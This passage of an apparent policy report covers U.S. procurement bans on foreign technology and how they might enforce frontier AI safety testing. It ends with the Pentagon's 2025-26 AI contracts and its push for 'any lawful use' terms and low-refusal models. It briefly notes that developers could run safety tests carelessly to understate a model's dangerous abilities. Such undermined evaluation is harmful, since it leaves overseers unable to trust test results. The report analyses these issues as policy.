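In GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026), Justice Department officials say they still have waivers to buy covered phones for work in countries where no other devices are compatible with the local networks.

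### What the ban cost

The interim rule estimated that Part B would cost companies at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. The government would spend another $11 billion, then $2.2 billion a year.

These figures are a poor guide to the real cost. About $11 billion of the companies' first-year total was paperwork. The FAR Council assumed that 102,792 contractors would each make the required statement 378 times, at three hours each time, which comes to about $107,000 per contractor. A second interim rule, in the Federal Register (2020), updated the government's registration system so that a company with nothing to report could make the statement just once a year. This should have removed most of the cost.

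However, the estimate left out the cost of searching for the equipment and replacing it, because officials had no reliable data on either. A company with old cameras in dozens of buildings could easily spend more on this than on the paperwork.

The FAR Council also predicted that some companies would leave the federal market and that the rule could discourage innovative technology firms in particular. The large cloud companies stayed, but they can afford compliance departments that start-ups cannot.

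### How well contractors complied

Agencies mostly rely on a company's own statement that it complies with the ban. In a case described in Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023), a losing bidder argued that its rival's products broke the ban. The Department of Veterans Affairs had relied on the rival's own statement, and GAO ruled that the department did not have to investigate further.

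That trust was sometimes misplaced. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a catalog from which federal agencies buy commercial products. Between 2018 and 2022, it found 32 prohibited items there, offered under 23 contracts. Some were antivirus products covered by an earlier ban on the Russian company Kaspersky. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023), all 23 contractors had declared that they neither provided nor used prohibited telecommunications items.

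The inspector general's auditors then examined those 23 contracts and 11 others that they had reason to suspect. Four still had prohibited items on their price lists. Because the auditors chose contracts where they expected violations, the result does not show how common violations were across the catalog. GSA was also slow to deal with the violations it knew about. One contractor took 140 days to remove an item, when the limit was 30. GSA's guidance suggested sending a letter of concern for each offense and refusing to extend the contract only after the fourth.

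The evidence from the government's own buildings is more encouraging. In 2019 the Pentagon counted more than 300 cameras and recorders from the five companies on its network. A scan in December 2025 found three devices. The two counts are not really comparable, because staff often inspected the cameras in person in 2019, while the later scan covered only the outer edge of the network. Four of the other five agencies that GAO reviewed found no such devices connected to their networks.

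But GAO did not ask them to look for equipment made by affiliates, because no authoritative public list of affiliates exists, though GSA knew of more than 400. Companies can also sell Chinese equipment under another name. Aventura, an American company, passed off Chinese surveillance equipment as its own and pleaded guilty to a fraud charge in 2024.

Both audits covered equipment that the government buys or owns. Neither included inspections of contractors' offices and warehouses to check compliance with Part B. As a result, Part B, the most ambitious part of the ban, has the least evidence about whether it works.

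Contractors also have an incentive not to disclose banned equipment. A company that admits to using a Huawei router may lose its bid, while one that wrongly denies it will probably never face an inspection. The American Bar Association's *Mind Your Due Diligence* calls the ban unwieldy in scope and warns that contractors could face suits under the False Claims Act. That threat should deter deliberate lies, but it is much weaker against a company that asked few questions, because the company can point out that the rule never required an audit.

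A proposed rewrite of the FAR would keep this "reasonable inquiry" standard and extend it to all of the FAR's supply chain bans, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). The rewrite would also give contractors 72 hours to report prohibited equipment, instead of the one business day that Section 889's clause allows.

### Why such a ban can work

Despite these weaknesses, Section 889 has advantages that few regulations share. A purchasing clerk can look for the name Huawei on a box or an invoice. Most American offices can replace a router with another brand in a few days. The law applies even if a company uses the equipment safely, so nobody has to argue about how much risk is acceptable. Because every federal sale depends on compliance, a large company has good reason to remove a $200 router even if no single contract would make it worth the trouble.

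The ban is harder to apply when one of these conditions is missing. Naming a manufacturer helps little if a seller has put its own label on a Chinese camera. In countries where Chinese companies built the phone networks, contractors had no substitute and agencies needed waivers. The answer to the yes-or-no question can also be unclear, since a company may not know whether it "uses" equipment that belongs to its landlord. The proposed FAR rewrite would state that certain activities do not count as use, according to *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

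It also helped that most contractors had no particular attachment to Huawei. They wanted to avoid the expense of switching, but the ban did not threaten their products or how they made them. Huawei had far more to lose, and unsuccessfully challenged the law in court.

### A developer with a foreign data center

Suppose a developer sells its model to the Pentagon under an ordinary FAR contract and runs the Pentagon's copy in Virginia. It also serves private customers from rented space in a data center in Southeast Asia. The landlord's Huawei switches carry data between the developer's servers there, and Hikvision cameras monitor the doors.

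The developer has no problem with Part A, because the service it sells to the Pentagon does not depend on any of this equipment. Part B is a problem, because the servers in Asia cannot work together without the switches, which makes the switches an essential component of a system that the developer uses. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a contractors' association, notes that Part B applies to overseas locations and commercial business, so it covers the site even though the site serves no government customers. The landlord's ownership of the switches is unlikely to help, because under the interim rule a company can "use" equipment that somebody else provides.

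The cameras are a harder case because the ban covers Hikvision equipment only if it serves one of the listed purposes, and lawyers could argue about whether a private data center is critical infrastructure. A cautious developer would have the landlord replace the cameras.

The developer must now search its own records. If a network diagram shows Huawei switches, the developer must disclose them, and agencies cannot give it a new contract unless the Director of National Intelligence grants a waiver. If its records do not name the manufacturer and the landlord refuses to say, the developer can answer that it does not use covered equipment. If one of its engineers later notices a Huawei label during a visit, the developer has one business day to report it.

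It could then buy new switches or move to another data center. Either might be expensive, but other companies make switches, so it would not have to choose between its Asian customers and the Pentagon.

The developer might also avoid Part B through its corporate structure. If a subsidiary rented the data center and served the local customers itself, the parent could argue that it did not use the switches. If the developer sold its model to the Pentagon only through an integrator, Part B would not bind it. It is less clear whether Part B would apply to the developer under an other transaction agreement, because Section 889 mentions only a "contract".

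### Part B rewritten for AI

If Congress copied Part B but replaced Huawei equipment with untested AI, agencies could not contract with any company that trained a frontier model without running a specified safety test. This ban would go further than the testing clause because it would make the test a condition of selling anything to any federal agency.

Suppose the same developer trains an experimental model in its Asian data center, uses it only for research and skips the test. The ban would make the developer ineligible for new federal contracts, even though the government would never buy or use that model. An enclave for government work would not restore its eligibility. The developer could keep its existing contracts until they came up for renewal, because Part B applies only when an agency signs, extends or renews a contract.

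The breadth of Section 889 would therefore work well for AI too. So would its yes-or-no question, if Congress specified the test and when developers had to run it, because the question would be whether a company ran the test on time. But a developer can run a test carelessly, for example by making little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, a problem that doesn't arise when the question is whether a company uses a Huawei switch. The ban would need rules on how to run the test, and those would bring back some of the arguments that a yes-or-no question avoids.

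Finding substitutes would be less of a problem than it was for Huawei equipment, because the developer would only have to run a test. The main burden would be the time this took, and the delay could be longer if Congress required outside testers and there were too few of them.

Specifying which models the ban covers would be harder, because Congress would have to define "frontier," perhaps by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers could train models just below the threshold, or argue that a new version was only an update to a model they had already tested. An official would need the power to revise the definition as the technology changed, much as the Secretary of Defense can add companies to the Huawei ban.

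If the ban relied on a company's own statement, a false statement about AI models would be easier to punish under the False Claims Act than one about equipment. A developer knows which models it has trained, whereas a company can honestly fail to notice a relabeled camera. But a false statement about models would also be harder to discover. GSA's staff can search a catalog for Huawei products, and the Pentagon can scan its network for them, while a model that a developer uses only internally may leave no trace outside the company. Congress should therefore replace the "reasonable inquiry" with stricter measures, such as inspections of the developer's training records and protection for employees who report violations.

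Limiting the ban to the company that signs the contract would be the worst feature to copy. OpenAI signed its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon through a company called OpenAI Public Sector LLC. If the ban covered only that company, OpenAI could train its models elsewhere in the group and leave the signing company with no models to test. Congress would have to extend the ban to parent companies and affiliates.

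A ban covering a contractor's whole business could be hard to enforce against SpaceX, which owns xAI. If xAI skipped a test, the government could not sign new contracts with SpaceX to launch military satellites. That would be a severe penalty, but the government might not be willing to impose it, because it would struggle to replace SpaceX's rockets. An agency that turns away a desk maker can usually buy desks from someone else, but there are only a few frontier developers, so the pressure to grant waivers would be strong. Keeping waivers short and publicly explaining each one would at least make it harder for them to become routine.

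Congress could instead follow Part B more closely and bar agencies from contracting with companies that *use* untested frontier models. Part B can hurt Huawei even if it sells nothing to the US government, because the ban applies to its customers. A similar ban would largely prevent AI developers from avoiding testing by refusing government work, because they could still lose customers with federal contracts, such as banks, universities and aircraft makers. Hegseth sought similar pressure in 2026, when he ordered military contractors to stop all commerce with Anthropic.

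Either version would fit into the proposed FAR rewrite, which has a separate category for bans that apply "regardless of connection to contract" (LexBlog, *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*, 2026). But a ban on use would be much harder to follow, because contractors would need to know which models were in all the software they used. The government could help by publishing a list of tested models, so contractors could again check for a name. Even then, roughly 100,000 contractors would have to check their software so that the government could influence perhaps a dozen developers.

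## Bans on named companies, from Kaspersky to DeepSeek

Section 889 covers a contractor's whole business, but most of the bans in which Congress names a company only keep that company's products off government computers and out of government work. Contractors can mostly still use the products elsewhere. Congress has used such bans against Kaspersky, TikTok and DeepSeek. It also requires the Pentagon to list Chinese companies with military ties, under Section 1260H of the 2021 NDAA, and other laws attach penalties to being listed.

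Kaspersky and Huawei sued over laws in which Congress banned them by name, and both lost. Companies that the Pentagon named have won several cases, and one of those victories later helped an American AI developer.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Russian company best known for antivirus software. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and may send suspicious ones to its maker, so American officials feared that the Russian government could use Kaspersky's products for spying. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find their Kaspersky products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them after 90. The department let the company respond in writing before the removals began.

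Congress went further that December. Since October 1, 2018, Section 1634 of the 2018 NDAA has barred all federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from using any product or service that Kaspersky developed or provided, even in part. The section has no waiver provision. The FAR clause that implements it prohibits contractors from supplying Kaspersky products to the government and from using them to produce data or other deliverables under the contract. Contractors must include the clause in all subcontracts, including commercial ones.

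Kaspersky's software was hard to remove completely. A Homeland Security official told a House committee in November 2017 that about 15 percent of agencies had found some on their systems. The Daily Beast reported in May 2018 that agencies were struggling to remove it because other companies had built Kaspersky's code into their own firewalls and routers. The ban covered that code too, but buyers could not tell from the packaging that a product contained it.

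Until 2024, the ban also did little for anyone outside the government. A hospital, for example, could legally buy software that Congress considered too dangerous for federal offices. That year, the Commerce Department used separate powers over foreign technology to stop Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States.

### TikTok

In December 2022 Congress ordered TikTok removed from federal devices because lawmakers feared that the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could pass users' data to the Chinese government. Agencies can make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

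An interim FAR rule extended the TikTok ban to contractors in June 2023. It covers any device that a contractor uses to perform the contract, even if an employee owns it, but not personal phones that are never used for the contract. An engineer who answers Pentagon email on her own phone must therefore delete TikTok from it. The clause applies to off-the-shelf purchases, and contractors must include it in all subcontracts.

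Little evidence shows how well contractors comply. The clause does not require them to certify anything, and few employers want to search their employees' phones. Even government agencies did not comply fully. In 2023, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters found that thousands of mobile devices used by tax investigators could still access TikTok. The White House opened a TikTok account in August 2025, while the law was still in force.

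### DeepSeek and High Flyer

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer backed by the hedge fund High Flyer. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Navy told its staff not to use it, and the Pentagon began to block access. Section 1532 of the 2026 NDAA made such restrictions a legal duty. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the Pentagon must keep covered AI off its systems and devices and remove any already there.

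The ban also applies to contractors, which the law firm Freshfields says may not use such AI while performing contracts with defense or intelligence agencies. It therefore covers work done under the contract, the second of the four depths, but not the contractor's other business.

The Secretary of Defense can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* also lists mission-critical functions. A Pentagon team could therefore get permission to study a DeepSeek model for weaknesses. Section 6604 of the same act instructs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek, or its successors, from intelligence agencies' systems and related ones.

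It is unclear how much DeepSeek software there was to remove. The Pentagon had blocked DeepSeek's website long before the act passed, but it is much harder to find a copy of the model inside another company's product.

Lawyers also disagree about how many other companies the ban covers. The summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines "covered artificial intelligence" as AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and entities associated with High Flyer. It has a separate category, "covered artificial intelligence companies," for those that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence. But the Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale both say the ban covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. A careful contractor should assume the broader reading, since it has much more to lose from violating the ban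 than from choosing a different model.

### An American product built on Chinese weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can download and modify them. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained to answer questions about topics the Chinese government censors.

Suppose an Ohio start-up downloads a DeepSeek model, trains it further on aircraft repair manuals and renames it. The model runs on the start-up's own servers in Columbus and sends no data to China. Can the start-up sell it to the Air Force?

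The ban would almost certainly still apply to a DeepSeek model that a start-up had trained further, because it depends on who developed the AI, not where the model runs. The start-up could argue that it had developed a new model, but most of what makes the model useful would still come from DeepSeek's training. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, anyone could avoid the ban with a few hours of extra training.

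The start-up has more freedom in other cases:

- **A coding tool.** Its engineers use a DeepSeek model to write software for the Air Force. The finished software contains no AI at all, but the engineers have used a banned model to perform the contract, so this is prohibited too.
- **A commercial product.** It sells a DeepSeek-based assistant to dentists. Section 1532 allows this, even if the start-up has a Pentagon contract for something else.
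- **Training data.** It trains its own model on answers that a DeepSeek model generated, a method called distillation. If it generates the answers for a Pentagon contract, it is using DeepSeek in that work. If it did so years earlier for a commercial product, the resulting model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and the start-up has a reasonable argument that DeepSeek did not develop it.

The start-up could switch to Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba that also includes open-weight models. Under AGORA's reading, being Chinese does not by itself make Qwen "covered artificial intelligence", but under the broader reading the ban covers it. Alibaba is also on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, which creates further problems from 2027. If the start-up wants Pentagon business, it would be much safer with an American open-weight model, even a somewhat worse one.

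A buyer may not always know which model it is buying, because a supplier could fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell access without disclosing its origin. Freshfields warns that complying with the ban requires research into where a model came from and who owns its developer. Contractors will therefore want suppliers to identify the original model in writing, much as they already ask who made a camera.

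The developers of the leading American models train their own base models, so they mainly have to keep DeepSeek out of the tools and data they use for Pentagon work. The ban is much harder on smaller companies that cannot afford to train a model from scratch.

### Why Congress can name a company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which punish someone without a trial, and losing government money can count as punishment. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom members of Congress considered subversive.

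Kaspersky argued that Congress had done the same to it. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit assumed that the clause protects companies and focused on whether the ban was a punishment. To decide that, courts ask whether the law resembles a historical form of punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose given the burden it imposes, and whether Congress meant to punish.

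The court found that the ban served an obvious purpose, protecting federal computers from Russian intrusion. Congress did not have to choose the mildest remedy or ban every risky company at once. The burden was also modest, because Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else. The company valued its federal licenses at under $54,000. Its separate challenge to the 2017 directive failed because the statute would have kept its products out of federal agencies anyway.

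Huawei had a better argument, because Section 889 also puts pressure on its private customers. But in *Huawei v. United States* (2020), a federal court in Texas held that this was not punishment either. Huawei could still do business in the United States, and its customers could choose between its equipment and federal money. The court accepted that Congress wanted to protect government networks and keep federal money from companies that might help China spy.

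Under these decisions, Congress could fairly easily keep a named American developer's model off Pentagon computers if it could point to a real security risk. A law that punished the developer for criticizing the government would be much closer to *Lovett*. A law that barred every defense contractor from doing business with the developer would be too, because the developer's loss could be enormous and have little to do with the security of the Pentagon's own systems.

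### How the Pentagon names a company

Under Section 1260H, Congress sets the criteria for the list and the Pentagon applies them. To be listed, a company must do commercial business and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also either have ties to the Chinese military, the security services or certain state bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" that helps China's defense industry.

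Neither requires the company to make weapons. The state bodies include China's industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies, and a company's ties to them can be informal. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Congress amended the section in December 2024 to cover companies "affiliated with" these bodies and defined the phrase as "in close formal or informal association". A company can count as a fusion contributor because the Chinese government selected it as a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers.

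The Pentagon published its latest 1260H list in June 2026, adding 65 entities, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) reports 10 removals and a new total of nearly 200.

The list includes several companies that matter for AI. Alibaba and Baidu develop large language models, CloudWalk makes facial recognition systems, and Unitree makes robots. CXMT produces memory chips, and Sugon builds servers and supercomputers.

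Since the 2024 amendments, the Pentagon has had to give a reason for each listing, but the reasons are very short. In the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), Alibaba's two-sentence entry states that the company is indirectly affiliated with the commission for state-owned companies and is a military-civil fusion contributor because of its affiliation with the industry ministry. Baidu's entry is the same apart from the name. Neither entry explains what the affiliation is.

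### How the list gained consequences

Congress first ordered a list of this kind in 1998, but the Pentagon did not publish one until 2020. In November of that year Donald Trump barred Americans from investing in the listed companies. Joe Biden moved the investment ban to a separate Treasury list in 2021. The new Section 1260H list, which Congress had created that January, was therefore mostly a warning at first. Its legal consequences came later, in other acts:

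| Law | When it applies | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 805 of the 2024 NDAA | From June 30, 2026 | Pentagon contracts with listed companies or entities they control |
| Section 851 of the 2025 NDAA | From June 30, 2026 | Pentagon contracts with companies whose lobbyists also represent listed companies |
| Section 805 of the 2024 NDAA | From June 30, 2027 | Pentagon purchases of certain products and services that include those of listed companies |
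| BIOSECURE Act of 2025 | Once its restrictions take effect; initial list due by December 18, 2026 | Federal purchases from certain biotechnology companies, and use of their products or services in federal contract work |

Cleary Trade Watch expects the direct contract ban to have limited immediate effect because of the kinds of companies on the list. Few of them were likely to be selling to the American military.

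The 2027 rule matters more because it applies to American sellers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best Value Awards* (2026) explains that the rule will bar contractors from supplying certain products that include a listed company's goods or services. The rule exempts components, which federal procurement law defines as items supplied as part of a larger item. A server with one CXMT memory chip may therefore be acceptable under this rule, although a separate law will restrict federal purchases of products containing CXMT's chips from December 2027.

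How the exemption applies to AI is less clear. If the Ohio start-up built its repair assistant on Qwen, it could argue that Alibaba's weights were only a component of a larger software product. That argument might work for a platform in which a small Qwen model sorts documents. It would be much less convincing for a product that is mostly a chatbot with Qwen writing all the answers. The broader reading of Section 1532 would prohibit both products.

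The lobbying ban had a faster effect. Washington's most powerful lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies once it began, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The ban puts pressure even on lobbying firms without Pentagon contracts, because clients that have such contracts would have to leave a firm that kept Alibaba. Alibaba argued in court filings described by Fortune (2026) that no established firm would give up access to tens of thousands of Pentagon contractors to represent it.

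Some of the worst damage to listed companies comes from customers and suppliers who leave even though the law does not require them to. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that helps develop and manufacture drugs, got about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from American customers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that within weeks of the company's addition to the Section 1260H list in June 2026, customers and suppliers had canceled contracts and moved to competitors. Many of them may have been preparing for the BIOSECURE Act, under which the government can restrict a company only if it is on that list.

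### Companies that fought their listings

The phone maker Xiaomi won the first major case over a listing under the 1998 law. The Pentagon had listed Xiaomi in January 2021, partly because its founder had received an award from China's industry ministry and partly because the company was investing in 5G and AI. In March, a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing. He pointed out that these technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and interpreted the law's phrase "affiliated with" as requiring common ownership or effective control. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi in May.

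Congress's looser definition of "affiliated with" makes that argument much harder today. But listed companies can still challenge the Pentagon's evidence and procedures, and did so with some success in August 2026.

The court blocked WuXi's listing while the case continues because it thought the Pentagon's justifications strayed from its own record. The Pentagon had cited three grounds: a stake of about 5 percent in WuXi held by a fund connected to a state-owned aircraft maker, a handful of studies that WuXi allegedly conducted with universities under a defense agency's supervision, and a single study that its subsidiary conducted with a military hospital.

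The Pentagon had also handled the process badly. In February 2026 it posted a version of the list that included WuXi, then withdrew it about an hour later. On June 8 WuXi wrote to dispute the reasons given in February and offered to answer questions. The Pentagon posted the final list within hours, with the same one-sentence reason for including the company.

The drone maker DJI was less successful in court. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could rely on a news article about the benefits China gives to companies with a certain official status. DJI was one of 1,636 companies with that status. DJI also objected that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status. The court rejected this argument because the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate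 every similar company before it lists one.

The D.C. Circuit sided with DJI on one point. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry, and a lower court had supplied its own reasons instead. The D.C. Circuit sent that question back because a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave.

DJI also complained that it had received no warning, but this claim failed because of how its lawyers argued it. To claim a right to advance notice, a company must show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away something more concrete. DJI argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was implausible because it was the world's leading drone maker. It did not argue that losing the right to compete for federal contracts was enough.

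Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, made that argument and won four days later. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the same judge wrote that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond before making the listing final. The Pentagon had warned that companies might use the notice to hide their ties to China. The court wanted a specific reason to expect this from Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

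Hesai's victory was limited because the court told the Pentagon to fix the process but left the listing in place. Garcia wrote in the full opinion that the company was by then also on the 2026 list, so canceling the older listing would have achieved little.

Alibaba sued in June 2026 over its listing and the lobbying ban. In October a federal judge in California barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they lobby for Alibaba (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). The order is preliminary and covers only lobbying for Alibaba, so contractors still have to avoid lobbyists who represent other listed companies. The judge did not rule on the listing itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停*, 2026).

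Nine days after the *Hesai* decision, the Northern District of California relied on it in ruling that the Pentagon should have warned Anthropic before labeling it a supply chain risk. The judge saw no principled reason to treat that label differently from a Section 1260H listing. A warning would also have given Anthropic the chance to correct, easily, a misunderstanding of its technology on which the Pentagon's assessment depended. The ruling leaves room for exceptions in urgent cases and for foreign companies without constitutional rights.

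### What the bans make an American developer do

An American company that trains its own models has only a few duties under these bans. It must keep DeepSeek out of its Pentagon work and TikTok off the phones it uses for that work. It must also avoid hiring lobbyists who represent listed companies, and from 2027 it must check whether what it sells to the Pentagon includes those companies' products.

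The lobbying ban is the broadest, because a developer cannot avoid it by using a separate lobbyist for its commercial business. Even so, a developer could follow all of these rules and train, test and protect its next model as before. The bans are meant to keep foreign suppliers out, so they set no limit on how dangerous an American model can be.

Bans on named companies also give those companies few ways to improve. Congress set no security requirements that Kaspersky could meet to have its products readmitted. Section 1260H is a little better in principle, because the Pentagon must review the list every year and remove companies that no longer meet the criteria. But the Pentagon has not described the affiliation it attributes to Baidu, so Baidu can hardly end it. DJI asked to be removed, and the Pentagon refused and listed it again.

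A list could regulate American developers if its criteria concerned their conduct. Suppose Congress told the Pentagon to list every developer that had trained a frontier model without running a specified safety test, and not to buy from any developer on the list. A developer could get off the list by running the test. Its claim that the law was a bill of attainder would be weak, because Congress would have named nobody and the developer could end the penalty itself.

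Under *Hesai*, the Pentagon would normally have to send the developer its unclassified evidence and consider the reply before listing the company. That seems a small burden in return for avoiding mistakes, such as confusing a new model with an update to one the developer had already tested. The requirement would also make it harder for officials to list a company just for criticizing them.

Such a list would depend less on companies' own statements than the AI version of Section 889 would, because the Pentagon would make the finding. The Pentagon would still need access to training records, or a duty on developers to report each new model, to catch models that a developer never released. Section 1260H and the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and DeepSeek provide neither.

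## The frontier AI contracts and the "any lawful use" term

The bans on foreign suppliers barely affect how an American developer builds its own models. Its agreements with the Pentagon could affect this much more. But the conditions that caused the most trouble in 2025 and 2026 were limits that a developer had placed on the Pentagon, which used its buying power to get rid of them.

### The four agreements of 2025

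The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made its first frontier AI award to OpenAI in June 2025, according to the Department of War. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three more, to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. CDAO's announcement that day (2025) named xAI as the fourth developer, so xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase. All four deals were other transaction agreements for prototypes.

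The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. The notices estimated that the work would end in July 2026, while Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. OpenAI's agreement now runs until June 2027. The agreement's entry in a database of federal awards, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million committed at the end of March 2026, although the entry may leave out classified work.

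The official notices used a single sentence to describe the companies' work, which was to develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges" both in combat and in the Pentagon's offices. CDAO added that it wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely by itself.

More details came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the planned uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

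None of the announcements mentioned a safety test that a model had to pass. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether it had vetted the four models before the awards and did not get a full answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group, accepted that some experimental projects might not need a risk assessment, but argued that these contracts did because the Pentagon said they addressed critical national security challenges.

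The released documents contain one safety duty. The Intercept found that the developers had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon anticipate the dangers of the next generation of models. This duty covers models that a company has not yet sold or even finished, but it only requires predictions. A developer could forecast that its next model would be dangerous and release it anyway. Khlaaf doubted that the companies were as good at forecasting as the contracts implied.

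### Limits written by the seller

Anthropic set the clearest restrictions in this period. Its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models, had a special version for defense work that companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon had to accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this version as more permissive than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analyzing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets without a human decision.

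Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had it. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic would probably learn about it only from Palantir or the press.

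The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

Google had set a different kind of limit some years earlier. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that it cancel its Project Maven contract, under which its AI labeled objects in drone footage. Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Google finished the contract but did not seek another, and said it would not develop AI for use in weapons. It continued other military work, such as detecting corrosion on Navy ships.

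Google could avoid weapons work by turning down a project. That is harder with a general-purpose model, because the same copy of Claude can summarize a maintenance manual and help choose targets. A developer that wants to allow the first and prevent the second has to restrict how its customer uses the model.

### The January 2026 memorandum

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, one on surveillance and one on autonomous weapons.

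On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand general policy in his AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials until July 8 to add "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The second instruction may go further than the first. A company could delete its usage policy and still sell a model trained to refuse certain requests. Tillipman reads Hegseth's wording as covering such technical safeguards too. The released OpenAI documents support this reading. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

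Other parts of the memorandum would make it harder for officials to add their own safety conditions. Hegseth made it a "primary procurement criterion" that the military have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon would have to fit any acceptance test into those 30 days. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid deployment, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in a statute. The board could therefore waive a testing clause that Pentagon officials wrote themselves.

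### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks on February 27, hours after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic from defense work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that afternoon that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered set of technical controls, according to a summary of the meeting seen by Fortune (2026).

OpenAI published some of the contract language the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The post named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language is weaker than those red lines because it lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes" and defines most of the limits by reference to existing rules.

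The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not require human control of a weapon if no other rule does. It also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but qualifies the ban with "as consistent with these authorities", referring to a list of surveillance laws and Pentagon directives.

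How much protection this gives depends on what the law already forbids. OpenAI said the Pentagon had made clear that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. An article in Tech Policy Press inferred from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that the government thinks such surveillance is sometimes legal. If OpenAI was right, it is hard to see why the Pentagon fought Anthropic's ban on such surveillance so strongly, unless it mainly objected to a vendor having any say in how its product is used.

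On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI published an amendment under which, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the restriction to tracking people with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted reports that the two sides had not yet signed the revised text.

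The amendment is a real improvement, especially on purchased data. Tillipman has two objections to its wording:

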